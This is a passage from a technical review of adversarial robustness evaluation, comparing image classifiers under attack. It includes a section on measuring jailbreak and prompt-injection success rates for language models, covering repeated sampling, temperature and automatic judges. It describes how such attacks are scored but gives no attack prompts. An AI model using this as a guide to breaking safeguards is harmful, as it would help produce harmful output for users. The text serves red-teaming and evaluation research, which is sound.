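| No attack | 76.8% | 76.9% |
| ε = 0.001 | 22.1% | 17.8% |
| ε = 4/255 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A limit of 0.001 is 0.255 on the 0-to-255 scale, about a quarter of the smallest change that an ordinary image file can store. The larger limit, 4/255, is nearly 16 times as big, and both networks score zero there, so they can't be ranked.

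The lead of 4.3 points at the smaller limit is too large to come from the choice of test images. For an accuracy p measured on n images, the standard error is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

On the 50,000 validation images, the standard error is 0.17 points for ResNet-50 and 0.19 for DeiT-S. If the two errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √(0.17² + 0.19²), or about 0.25 points, and the lead is 17 times as large.

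### Variation between training runs

This calculation applies only to the two networks that Bai and colleagues tested. Training starts from random weights and uses the images in random order, so a second ResNet-50 trained with the same recipe would be a slightly different network. Bai and colleagues report no repeat runs. If robust accuracy has a standard deviation of s between runs, the difference between two networks has a standard deviation of √2 · s. A lead of 4.3 points could plausibly be due to chance if s is about 1.5 points or more.

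Accuracy without an attack varies much less than that. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (Le and Cao, 2026) cites a study of 50 ResNet-50s that differed only in their random seed, and their ImageNet accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.1 points. But robustness can vary far more than accuracy. Le and Cao trained ten small networks on MNIST, changing only the seed, and tried to prove that each was robust on 100 images. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.057 points, while the share of images proved robust at ε = 0.007 averaged 54.3% with a standard deviation of 28.9 points.

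The spread is large partly because the curve falls steeply. The average share with a proof was 81.6% at ε = 0.006 and 22.3% at 0.008, a drop of about 30 points for every 0.001. A spread of 28.9 points therefore corresponds to about 0.001 in ε, or 14% of the limit. The curve for ResNet-50 on ImageNet is also steep, falling by 59 points between ε = 0 and ε = 0.001. If it falls at a steady rate, DeiT-S's lead of 4.3 points corresponds to a 7% difference in ε.

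Le and Cao's figures may not carry over to attacks on ImageNet networks, though. They are based on proofs, each with a five-minute time limit, so some of the spread may come from how easy each network is to verify. On a second dataset, photographs of frost on Mars, the standard deviation was between 4.9 and 6.3 points at five of the six limits. With only 100 test images, chance could produce a standard deviation of up to about 5 points.

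Adversarially trained networks may vary less. *Long-tailed Adversarial Training with Self-Distillation* (2025) reports five runs of an adversarially trained ResNet-18, in which accuracy under PGD ranged from 22.12% to 22.52%. Repeating the attack on the same model doesn't measure variation between training runs. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack with four random seeds on each of four models, and each model's accuracy barely changed, but they didn't retrain the models.

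### Equal robustness after adversarial training

Both networks scored zero at a perturbation limit of 4/255, so Bai and colleagues next trained them adversarially at that limit. DeiT-S at first reached only about 4% accuracy under a five-step attack, because its strong data augmentation made the adversarial images too hard to learn. Introducing the augmentation gradually over the first ten epochs raised its accuracy to about 44%.

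ResNet-50 was less robust than DeiT-S until its activation function was replaced. An activation function is a simple function that a network applies to values between its layers. ResNet-50 normally uses ReLU, which sets negative values to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. DeiT-S uses GELU, a smooth curve of similar shape.

| Attack | ResNet-50 with ReLU | ResNet-50 with GELU | DeiT-S |
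|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66.77% | 67.38% | 66.50% |
| PGD, 5 steps | 38.70% | 44.01% | 43.95% |
| PGD, 100 steps | 32.26% | 40.27% | 40.32% |
| AutoAttack | 26.41% | 35.51% | 35.50% |

With GELU, the two networks are equally robust under every attack. A weak attack can understate the difference between models. In the table, DeiT-S leads the ReLU network by 5.25 points under five-step PGD and by 9.09 points under AutoAttack.

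Bai and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can match the robustness of transformers if they adopt transformers' training recipes. "Training recipe" is a loose term here because it includes the activation function, which is part of the network. The parts of the recipe that concern training itself did not help. Adversarial training of ResNet-50 collapsed with AdamW, DeiT-S's optimiser, and became unstable with strong augmentation. *In Context Learning with Vision Transformers* (2025) wrongly credits AdamW and augmentation for the equal robustness.

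The recipe did matter for DeiT-S. When Bai and colleagues trained it adversarially with ResNet-50's recipe, its accuracy under 100 steps of PGD fell by 8.4 points to 31.9%, slightly below the ReLU ResNet-50's 32.26%. A researcher who used this recipe for both networks would find no advantage for the transformer, but the transformer would be badly trained.

### A patch attack with the opposite result

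Bai and colleagues also attacked networks with standard training by covering up to 10% of the image with four textured patches, without limiting how much the covered pixels changed. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy and ResNet-50 only 19.7%, but the ResNet-50 had trained without the three kinds of augmentation used for DeiT-S: RandAug, which applies random alterations to an image; MixUp, which blends two images; and CutMix, which pastes part of one image over another.

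| Network | Augmentation | Accuracy under patch attack |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | none | 19.7% |
| ResNet-50 | RandAug | 24.3% |
| ResNet-50 | MixUp | 31.5% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix | 49.1% |
| ResNet-50 | CutMix and RandAug | 52.4% |
| ResNet-50 | all three | 48.6% |
| DeiT-S | all three | 47.7% |

The 28-point gap between ResNet-50 and DeiT-S disappears when both are trained with the same augmentation. CutMix alone is enough to close it, probably because it trains the network on partly covered images. The 52.4% result for ResNet-50 is a less fair comparison, because Bai and colleagues chose it from eight combinations but tried only one for DeiT-S.

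### The lead that remains unexplained

Neither result explains why DeiT-S did better at ε = 0.001. The equality under small perturbations holds for adversarially trained networks, and the patch attack is a different kind of attack. In the original test, the networks matched in size, training epochs and clean accuracy but differed in optimiser, learning-rate schedule, augmentation and activation function. Any of these differences, or the architecture itself, could have produced the 4.3-point lead.

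Bai and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 with DeiT-S's optimiser, schedule and augmentation, and it reached 76.3% accuracy. Attacking this network could have helped separate the effect of the training recipe from that of the architecture, but they report no AutoAttack result for it. They tested its robustness only on unusual images, such as corrupted or stylised photographs. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are hard to classify, it scored 4.5% and DeiT-S scored 12.2%. Architecture may well explain that gap, but robustness to unusual images is different from robustness to adversarial attacks.

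Even the match in clean accuracy depends on the training recipe. After 300 epochs, the usual training length for DeiT-S, ResNet-50 reached only 78.1%, compared with 79.9% for DeiT-S.

Training settings can change a model's robustness even when its architecture stays the same. Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*, found that a lower learning rate improved robustness to transferred adversarial examples by up to 64%, while a higher one improved robustness to attacks that query the model by up to 28%. If two architectures are trained with different learning rates, which one is more robust could therefore depend on the kind of attack.

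### Comparisons since 2025

*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) is the most useful recent comparison of networks without adversarial training. It tested networks that had learned general features from unlabelled ImageNet photographs. Two of the training methods, DINO and MoCo v3, had public versions for both ResNet-50 and a transformer of similar size. The table shows these networks' accuracy under 20 steps of PGD at a limit of 0.25. This limit is evidently on the 0-to-255 scale, which makes it almost the same as Bai's smaller limit.

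| Training method | ResNet-50, no attack | ResNet-50, PGD | Transformer, no attack | Transformer, PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 75.28% | 25.65% | 76.95% | 50.98% |
| MoCo v3 | 74.57% | 42.39% | 73.21% | 33.35% |

The transformer leads by 25 points with DINO and trails by 9 with MoCo v3. The two ResNet-50s have nearly the same clean accuracy but differ by almost 17 points under attack, about four times DeiT-S's lead over ResNet-50.

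Longer training also raised the scores. For ResNet-50s trained with a third method, SwAV, accuracy under attack rose from 18.94% after 100 epochs to 26.48% after 800, while clean accuracy rose from 72.02% to 75.27%. Çağatan and colleagues conclude that training length has little effect, but they average over many attacks, including some that reduce every network's accuracy to near zero and others that barely lower it.

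The study controls for training data, approximate size and the self-supervised method. It uses one public network of each kind, so it can't control the rest of the training recipe or measure variation between runs.

The attack may also have been too weak. DINO's ResNet-50 had 24.68% accuracy after one attack step, but 25.65% after 20 steps and 25.85% after 40. Athalye and colleagues list single-step attacks outperforming iterative ones as a warning sign. An ordinary ResNet-50 had 35.26% accuracy under the 20-step attack, about twice the 17.8% that Bai's ResNet-50 had under AutoAttack at almost the same limit. The two networks had similar clean accuracy, so much of this difference probably comes from the attacks. A stronger attack could therefore shrink or reverse some of the differences in the table.

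Comparisons of adversarially trained networks also disagree. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) tested 36 architectures on ImageNet with 20 steps of PGD. The table shows three of them, with perturbation limits on the 0-to-255 scale. ResNetRS50 is a newer, larger version of ResNet-50.

| Network | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 45.33% | 20.56% | 8.15% |
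| ResNetRS50 | 53.02% | 27.09% | 11.89% |
| ViT-Small/16 | 52.07% | 22.51% | 7.36% |

The transformer beats ResNet-50 at the two smaller limits but loses to it at the largest, and it loses to ResNetRS50 at all three. Awad and colleagues say they trained all the networks with identical protocols, but they list different optimisers and learning-rate schedules for the two families. The transformers also trained for a fixed 300 epochs, while the convolutional networks stopped early.

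In *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) used one recipe to train 20 architectures adversarially on CIFAR-10 under the maximum norm. A ResNet kept 45.40% accuracy under AutoAttack and a vision transformer kept 38.00%. When the attack was limited by the sum of the pixel changes instead, the ResNet kept 15.90% and the transformer 39.27%. However, the ResNet was more than twice as large as the transformer, and a shared recipe can suit one architecture better than another.

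The mismatch in size also persists. *How Much Do $\ell_1$ Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) attacks ResNet-50 and the much larger ViT-B/16, both with published weights. That is reasonable for studying an attack, but a difference between the two networks would be weak evidence about the effect of architecture.

### Large pretrained models

Results for DINOv2, a family of transformers pretrained on a large set of unlabelled images, seem to conflict. In *Backbone is All You Need* (2026), PGD succeeded on at most 62% of images against synthetic-image detectors built on DINOv2. The paper attributes this to stable features and a smooth loss surface without the sharp gradients that PGD exploits. But *Robustness Tokens* (2025) calls DINOv2 extremely vulnerable to PGD, and *Beyond Classification* (2025) reports that plain PGD severely reduced the performance of a small version.

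The tasks and the attacks' goals differ, which may explain the conflict. In *Robustness Tokens*, the attack maximizes the change in the model's internal features, while an attack on a detector has to change the detector's answer. The 62% could also be a sign of gradient masking.

The effects of model size and training data are hard to separate because the largest of these models usually learn from the most images. Among the 36 vision models that Zimmerli and colleagues tested, the correlation between the two was 0.59. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a 13.4-point lower attack success rate, and a tenfold increase in data with a 3.2-point lower rate. None of these attacks used gradients. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) found the opposite pattern for size under 20 steps of PGD. The smallest of three DINOv2 models performed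 best in a defended system that detects product defects in photographs. It was already the best of the three without an attack, and its lead grew under attack.

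## Attack success rates reported for language models

Researchers also use attack success rates to compare language models. The attacker usually wants the model to comply with a harmful request that it would normally refuse, and an attack that achieves this is called a jailbreak. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, January 2026) examines when it makes sense to compare two such rates, and concludes that many published comparisons don't support the claims based on them.

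### The rate and the quantity it estimates

Suppose a new attack succeeds on 65% of the requests in a test and an older one on 40%. These figures describe only that test. Anyone who concludes that the new attack is better is also making a claim about other requests and responses, and is using the figures to estimate each attack's unknown probability of success on the kind of request the researchers care about. Statisticians call the quantity being estimated an estimand.

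Medical trials work the same way. Doctors use survival rates from trials to estimate survival among future patients. If 65% of patients on a new drug were alive after two years, and 40% of patients on the standard treatment were alive after three, the comparison doesn't show that the drug is better. Adding more patients wouldn't help, because one rate would still estimate two-year survival and the other three-year survival.

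Chouldechova and colleagues set two conditions for comparing attack success rates. First, the estimated quantities must be worth comparing, unlike two-year and three-year survival rates. Second, each rate must be a valid measurement of its quantity. To define that quantity, researchers have to specify what counts as success, the distribution of requests, and the conditions under which the attacker works.

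### One attempt against 392

The paper's main example is a 2023 study in which Huang and colleagues attacked Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. Their own attack left each request unchanged and varied only the model's generation settings. It succeeded on 89% of requests, while a gradient-based attack succeeded on 31%. However, their attack collected 392 responses to each request (eight at each of 49 settings) and kept the most promising one, while the gradient-based attack got only one response. If a request has a 1% chance of success per response, the chance of at least one success in 392 responses is 98%.

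Chouldechova and colleagues tested how much the settings mattered. They collected 49 responses to each of the same 100 requests at every setting. One setting is the temperature. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing at random according to softmax probabilities. The temperature divides the logits before the softmax, so a higher temperature makes unlikely tokens more common. The original study used temperatures up to 1.0, and Chouldechova and colleagues added 1.5 and 2.0.

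With one attempt per request, the success rate stayed at about 20% except at the highest temperatures. The best-of-49 rate, which counts a request as broken if any of its 49 responses succeeds, rose with temperature.

At low temperatures, many requests had almost no chance of success. At higher temperatures, more of them had a small chance, while other requests succeeded less often. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-attempt average, but a request with a small chance per attempt is much more likely to succeed at least once in 49 attempts. The table shows the effect with invented figures for 100 requests.

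| Temperature | Chance for 20 requests | Chance for the other 80 | One attempt | Best of 49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 100% | 0% | 20% | 20% |
| High | 80% | 5% | 20% | 94% |

The single-attempt rate isn't always this flat. On the smaller Llama 2 7B Chat, it rose more clearly with temperature.

Repeated sampling can also rival elaborate attacks. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from an evaluation of 17 jailbreaks and sent each one unchanged to the 7B model 50 times at a temperature of 2.0. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original evaluation, which allowed about 50 attempts, the best jailbreak reached 88% on this model and most others stayed below 60%.

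The 83% may be too high, though. It relies on a classifier that Huang and colleagues had trained to recognise successful attacks, and Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, compared their classifier with other ways of judging success. They sent 50 unchanged requests to the same 7B model 100 times each, at a temperature of 0.8:

| Method of judging | Requests with at least one success |
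|---|---|
| No stock refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Huang's classifier | 80% |
| A larger language model with written criteria | 50% |
| Informal check by hand | about 42% |

Some of the responses were incoherent text that happened to contain words from the request. Such text is probably more common at a temperature of 2.0.

### Rankings that change with the number of attempts

*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares two attacks on OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini. One attack was less successful with a single attempt per request but had overtaken the other by 15 attempts. This happened because the two attacks differ in how much their chance of success varies from input to input. The same kind of difference makes restarts matter more for some image classifiers than for others.

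They modelled this variation with a beta distribution, which describes how probabilities are spread between 0 and 1. Under this model, the share of requests that survive N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^−a, where a depends on how many requests have a very small chance of success. If a is 0.3, ten times as many attempts halve the share that survive. From 100 attempts per request, Feng and colleagues predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method takes each request's observed success rate as its true chance, so it treats any request that survived 100 attempts as unbreakable. Its predictions were off by 12.04 points.

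The same formula could be tried on restarts, but it assumes that the attack eventually succeeds on every input. Some images have no adversarial example within the limit, so no number of restarts will succeed on them.

Nguyen and colleagues found that the ranking of two attacks on Vicuna-7B, an open model, reversed when they changed the number of responses allowed per request. The first attack succeeded on 32% of requests with one response each, and the second on 64% with up to 25. When both were allowed up to five, the first succeeded on 66% and the second on 16%. In the second comparison, the second attack also had to search from one starting point instead of five, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

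Some developers now publish attack success rates for different numbers of attempts. VentureBeat reports such figures for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, covering prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the model reads. When the model operated a graphical interface without extra safeguards, the attack succeeded 17.8% of the time with one attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200. As with restarts on images, some cases were evidently much harder than others, because otherwise the attack would have succeeded in nearly all cases within 200 attempts. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed.

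VentureBeat compared safety documents from spring 2026 and found that Anthropic gave attack success rates by number of attempts for Claude Opus 4.8, while OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5. The companies also used different tests, so their figures don't show which model is safer.

### Errors by the automatic judge

Researchers can't read hundreds of thousands of responses, so they usually leave the decision about success to a program, often another language model. This judge makes two kinds of error: it misses real successes and it counts failures as successes. If v is the true success rate, h the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts, the expected measured rate for single attempts is

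measured rate = h · v + f · (1 − v)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true attack success rate of 50%. The judge labels 80% of each system's responses correctly, but its errors differ between the two. The values of h and f below follow from their figures.

| System | h | f | True rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 76% | 16% | 50% | 46% |
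| B | 90% | 30% | 50% | 60% |

B seems less safe only because the judge is more likely to call its responses harmful. The judge's overall accuracy is 80% for both systems, so reporting it for each wouldn't reveal the problem. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's performance separately for each system and each attack.

In one published case, the choice of judge reversed the ranking of two models. A rule-based judge gave attack success rates of 24% on a Claude Haiku model and 40% on a Claude Sonnet model, while a judge based on ChatGPT gave 64% and 36%, respectively.

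*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four automatic judges with 6,642 human labels. On a set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were on average only slightly better than chance. Their accuracy also depended on the model under attack. For requests without a jailbreak, one judge correctly labeled 45% of the responses from Llama-3.1-8B and 58% of those from a larger Gemma model.

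These figures make the judges look worse than they would in ordinary use, because people labelled only responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to judge. But errors on flagged responses matter most, because those responses are counted as successful attacks.

False successes also build up over repeated attempts. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that a judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, independently each time, will report success on 39.5% of requests after 50 attempts even if the model never gives a harmful response. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that relied on taking many samples had the highest reported success rate, but the lowest after each attack's rate was multiplied by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that people also found harmful. This correction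 can lower the rate too much when a request has several flagged responses, because only one has to be harmful for the attack to succeed. With a precision of 30% and three independent flagged responses, the chance that at least one is harmful is 66%.

A rate can also be invalid because the requests aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues took ten requests about political activities from the same evaluation of 17 jailbreaks and checked them against the OpenAI policy they were supposed to violate. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, complying with two clearly would not have, and the other seven were borderline. Developers also make different choices about what their models should refuse, and *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) warns that overall scores can mix up these choices with a model's resistance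 to attack.

### How far the comparison with image classifiers goes

Most parts of a language-model test have a counterpart in the image tests:

| Language models | Image classifiers |
|---|---|
| Attempts per request | Restarts |
| Distribution of requests | Distribution that the test images come from |
| Attacker's access and other conditions | ε, step size, iterations and loss |
| Judge | Comparison with the correct label |

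An attack with 100 restarts has more chances to succeed than an attack run once, so it is a mistake to compare the success rate of one on one classifier with that of the other on another classifier. Comparing one language model response with the best of 392 is the same mistake. Success rates at different values of ε are not directly comparable either, just as two-year survival rates are not comparable with three-year rates.

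If every image model faces the same ε and the same images, the true success rates are worth comparing, but the attack may measure them more accurately for some models than for others. The judge formula also applies here, with v as the share of images that have an adversarial example within the limit and h as the share of those that the attack finds. Since f is zero, the measured rate is h · v. If v is 90% for two models, but the attack finds 95% of the vulnerable images on one and 60% on the other, the measured rates are 85.5% and 54%. Gradient masking causes this kind of error by lowering h more for some models than for others.

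For images, f is zero because no judge is needed to tell whether a label is wrong, so extra restarts can't add false successes. For a language model, extra attempts find more real successes but also produce more false ones, so the measured rate can be too high as well as too low.

Text also has no agreed counterpart of ε. In *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain that image attacks need a limit to keep the change small enough for the original label to remain correct. If an attacker replaces a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, a classifier that answers "dog" hasn't been fooled. But a harmful response is unwanted whatever the input was, so researchers usually let the attacker write anything. Rando and colleagues add that gradients are much less useful for searching through text and that the best attacks often come from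 human experts. The number of weaknesses a test finds can therefore depend on who carries it out.

*Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures the attacker's effort by the amount of computation used. This gives different attacks a common scale, but a limit on computation restricts how long the attacker searches rather than how much the input may change, so it is closer to a limit on iterations and restarts than to ε.

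Without an ε, it is harder to distinguish language models when an attack works on nearly all of them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, points out that an attack with a 90% success rate on both safe and unsafe models can't help tell them apart. Researchers testing image classifiers can lower ε until the scores differ. For language models, they can allow fewer attempts or choose requests that the models refuse more reliably, but they have no standard scale for how much harder this makes the attack.

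## A procedure for comparing models that were not adversarially trained

In most of the misleading comparisons described so far, researchers ran the same attack on every model, and the attack missed more adversarial examples on some models than on others. The reasons differed, and so did the changes that corrected the results:

| What weakened the attack | Example | What corrected the result |
|---|---|---|
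| Steps too short to reach the limit | Network-traffic detector | Larger steps |
| Many small peaks in the loss | Logit squeezing on MNIST | Larger steps and 10,000 restarts |
| Gradients that round to zero | Atzmon's CIFAR-10 network | The margin loss, or rescaled logits |
| A loss that jumps between plateaus | Xiao's networks | Slopes averaged over random shifts |
| Gradients that reverse at each step | Reinforcement-trained network | Images transferred from another network |

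None of these corrections works in every case. Larger steps helped on the squeezed network but made no difference on Atzmon's. In other cases, the comparison was flawed. For example, ResNet-50 and DeiT-S both scored zero at the larger limit, and their training recipes differed.

### Equal settings or settings tuned to each model

Researchers disagree about what makes a comparison fair. Some use the same attack settings for every model, and others use the settings that work best against each one.

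*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* used a shortened version of AutoAttack, which gave accuracies about 0.5 points above the leaderboard's. The paper argues that this doesn't affect the comparison because every model faced the same settings. That is true only if the shorter attack overestimates every model's accuracy by about the same amount.

It can fail badly when the models differ more. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness*, Dong, Fu and colleagues (2019) attacked eight CIFAR-10 models with the basic iterative method, using α = 0.15ε and 20 iterations for all of them, and left tuning to later work. The table shows the accuracy of three models at ε = 8/255. NATTACK is a gradient-free attack.

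| Model | Single step | Iterative attack | NATTACK |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-56, standard training | 21.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Three networks trained to make diverse predictions | 56.0% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
| Adversarially trained network | 56.0% | 48.3% | 48.6% |

Under identical settings, the iterative attack overestimated the robustness of the three-network ensemble by at least 9.8 points, but NATTACK revealed no error in its estimate for the adversarially trained network.

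Equal settings are meant to show how often an attacker succeeds against each model with a given amount of effort. Tuned settings come closer to measuring robust accuracy, which depends on how many images have an adversarial example. Dong and colleagues plot accuracy against the number of iterations to show how an attack's success depends on effort. On that plot, a model whose accuracy falls to zero after 100 iterations is more resistant than one whose accuracy falls to zero after 10, although the true robust accuracy of both is zero.

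How much effort an attack takes seldom matters when the attacker has the model's weights. Carlini and colleagues point out that few realistic attackers could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, criticise the use of fixed iteration counts to equalise effort in studies of black-box attacks, where the attacker can't see inside the target model. In one test, a transfer attack called MIDI-FGSM did slightly worse than a rival, SMI-FGSM, when both ran for 100 iterations. But MIDI-FGSM was nearly twice as fast, and did better when both ran for 30 minutes per batch of images. MIDI-FGSM's success rate rose from under 20% at the usual 40 iterations to nearly 80% with enough time. They recommend running attacks until the success rate levels off, or giving each attack equal time if time is limited.

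The point about comparing attacks also applies to comparing models. If computing a gradient takes four times as long on one network as on another, 100 iterations take four times as long too, so identical settings don't equalise the attacker's effort across models either.

Tuning can bias the comparison, because a researcher who tries harder to break a rival's model will make it look less robust. A researcher can avoid this by running the same search on every model, with the same list of step sizes, losses and other attacks and the same rule for when to stop, and keeping the most damaging result for each image. Unlike in most experiments, keeping the best of many results doesn't exaggerate the effect here, as long as the model isn't random, because anyone can check that each adversarial example lies within the limit and fools the model.

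Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, also ranks models by their results under the strongest attack. If model A does better than model B under a weak attack but worse under a strong one, B is more robust. He warns against comparing one model's score under standard attacks with another model's score under an attack designed for that model, which he calls the most common comparison in the literature.

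The procedure below draws on a checklist for testing defences that Carlini and colleagues published in 2019. They warn against following it mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences known at the time didn't pass them all.

### Step 1: State the claim and the limits

A strong attack on both models is enough to test whether a particular ResNet-50 is more robust than a particular DeiT-S. Testing whether convolutional networks are more robust than transformers also requires matched training recipes and several training runs, because that claim is about two kinds of network rather than two sets of weights.

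The researcher should also state the norm, the range of ε, whether the attack is targeted, and what the attacker knows. It helps to settle these before seeing any results. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) give a toy example in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*. At one value of ε, the first classifier makes no errors and the second misclassifies half the points. At twice that value, the first misclassifies every point and the second still misclassifies half. A researcher who chose ε after seeing these results could make either classifier look much better.

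### Step 2: Choose limits at which the models still differ

The usual perturbation limits are too large for comparing most networks with standard training. A small convolutional network that Risse and colleagues tested on CIFAR-10 misclassified 60% of images at ε = 1/255, 99% at 4/255 and 100% at 8/255. For the ResNet-56 that Dong and colleagues tested, the median smallest change that caused an error was about 0.5/255. Even smaller limits can be necessary for ImageNet networks.

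Suya and colleagues had the same problem when comparing attacks. Nearly all the attacks succeeded on almost every image when the model had standard training and the perturbation limit was large. Lowering the limit from 16/255 to 8/255 brought some success rates below 60% and made the attacks easier to tell apart.

The researcher can first find where each model starts to fail by testing about 100 images with an attack that estimates the minimum perturbation. They can then choose five or more perturbation limits that take accuracy from about 90% to about 5%. Doubling the limit each time is convenient because accuracy usually falls fast at first and then levels off.

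The altered images must stay in floating-point form, because an ordinary image file would round the smallest of these changes away.

### Step 3: Tune the attack on each model

The step size α should be a fixed fraction of the perturbation limit ε, so that the attack can reach the limit at every value of ε. Carlini and colleagues note that an attack needs more iterations when the limit is larger or the steps are smaller. With α scaled to ε, about the same number of iterations should therefore be enough at every limit, though this is worth checking.

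For each model and each limit, the researcher can:

1. Try several step sizes, for example ε/10, ε/4, ε and 2ε, or use Auto-PGD.
2. Try the cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses, with and without target classes.
3. Double the iterations without shrinking the steps, until robust accuracy stops falling.
4. Add random restarts, at least ten to begin with, until they also stop breaking new images.

An image counts as broken if any run fools the model at any step, so only the surviving images need further attacks.

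The smaller the difference between the models, the more complete the search has to be. Suppose the number of broken images differs by 60 between the models. If the last doubling of restarts broke another 20 images on one model, the search should continue. If it broke only one or two, more restarts are unlikely to change the ranking, although a different kind of attack still might.

### Step 4: Add other kinds of attack and check for failure

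A search over step sizes and losses still relies on the model's gradients. Carlini and colleagues therefore advise adding at least one attack that doesn't use gradients and one transfer attack. Transfer attacks take little extra work in a comparison, because the researcher already has adversarial examples for each model and can try them on the others.

Attacks used together can each get a different amount of computation. Scionis and colleagues built combinations of minimum-norm attacks by repeatedly adding whichever attack improved the result most per query. They gave some attacks only 100 to 200 of a possible 1,000 queries, because additional queries rarely produced smaller changes. With 4,000 queries per image under the Euclidean norm, the combination matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 models.

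The masking checks from the section on kernel machines compare the results of different attacks. Pintor and colleagues instead look for signs of trouble inside a single attack. They defined six indicators of attack failure:

| Indicator | When it signals a problem | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradients | The gradient is zero or can't be computed | Replace the part of the model that causes it |
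| Unstable predictions | The loss changes by 10% or more, on average, at random points very close to the image | Average the loss over many such points |
| Silent success | An earlier step fooled the model but the last one didn't | Keep the best step |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still produced at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | Use larger steps or more of them |
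| Transfer failure | The attack fools a stand-in model but not the real one | Use a better stand-in or a different loss |
| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a perturbation limit | Change the loss |

The first two checks need only about ten images, so a researcher can run them before the full attack. The researcher can then use the attack's record to detect silent success, incomplete optimisation and transfer failure. If the attack fails and none of these checks explains why, the researcher can run it on about ten images with no limit on the perturbation size.

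Pintor and colleagues applied the indicators to seven defences, using 100 test images for each. The table shows five of them.

| Defence | Problems in the original test | Original accuracy | After the remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive distillation | Unavailable gradients, unconstrained failure | 95% | 1% |
| Only the largest values kept in each layer | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 67% | 9% |
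| Random changes to the image | Unstable predictions, silent success, incomplete optimisation | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble of diverse networks | Incomplete optimisation, unconstrained failure | 48% | 0% |
| JPEG compression | Unavailable gradients, transfer failure | 74% | 1% |

The other two defences fell from 77% to 1% and from 75% to 3%. The indicators also raised doubts about six published models whose robustness had seemed well established. Auto-PGD without a perturbation limit failed on at least two of ten images for each model. Pintor and colleagues call these evaluations unreliable but didn't go on to find lower accuracies.

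No indicator triggered for a Wide-ResNet with standard training, but the attack succeeded on all 100 images at ε = 8/255, so there was no attack failure to detect. The indicators are more useful at small perturbation limits, where the attack fails on some images.

The indicators can also miss problems. The test for unavailable gradients checks whether the gradient is zero everywhere, so it would miss the rounding errors described earlier that leave a tiny gradient with the wrong sign. An attack stuck on a low peak has stopped improving, so it can pass the test for incomplete optimisation. Pintor and colleagues acknowledge that a more powerful attack may still succeed when no indicator is triggered.

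### Step 5: Plot the whole curve

*Adversarial Robustness Curves* (2019) proposed reporting the whole robustness curve instead of a single point on it. Even so, Risse and colleagues found that 12 of 22 papers on adversarial robustness at three major conferences in 2019 and 2020 gave results for only one limit.

Their own tests of CIFAR-10 networks with the same architecture but different training show what that can hide. The table gives the accuracy of four of these networks.

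| Training | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Robust loss | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Margins enlarged in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training ranks first at the smallest perturbation limit, second at 4/255 and third at 8/255. Risse and colleagues also proved that for any two sets of limits with none in common, there are data and two models such that one model is more robust at every limit in the first set and the other is more robust at every limit in the second.

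Dong and colleagues found that TRADES, a form of adversarial training, was more robust than ordinary adversarial training at ε = 0.05 but less robust at ε = 0.15, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Some rankings also changed with the number of attack iterations. More recently, Scionis and colleagues varied the perturbation limit in AutoAttack and found that 17 CIFAR-10 models moved at least five places in the ranking under the Euclidean norm.

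The invented example below shows how to read such curves for two models with standard training. Both models classify the same 1,000 images correctly before the attack, and the limits are on the 0-to-255 scale.

| ε | Model A | Model B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 80% | 72% | 8 points |
| 0.5 | 55% | 52% | 3 points |
| 1 | 20% | 26% | −6 points |
| 2 | 3% | 6% | −3 points |
| 4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

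The median minimum perturbation is the limit at which accuracy reaches 50%. For both models it lies between 0.5 and 1. If the curves are straight there, the medians are

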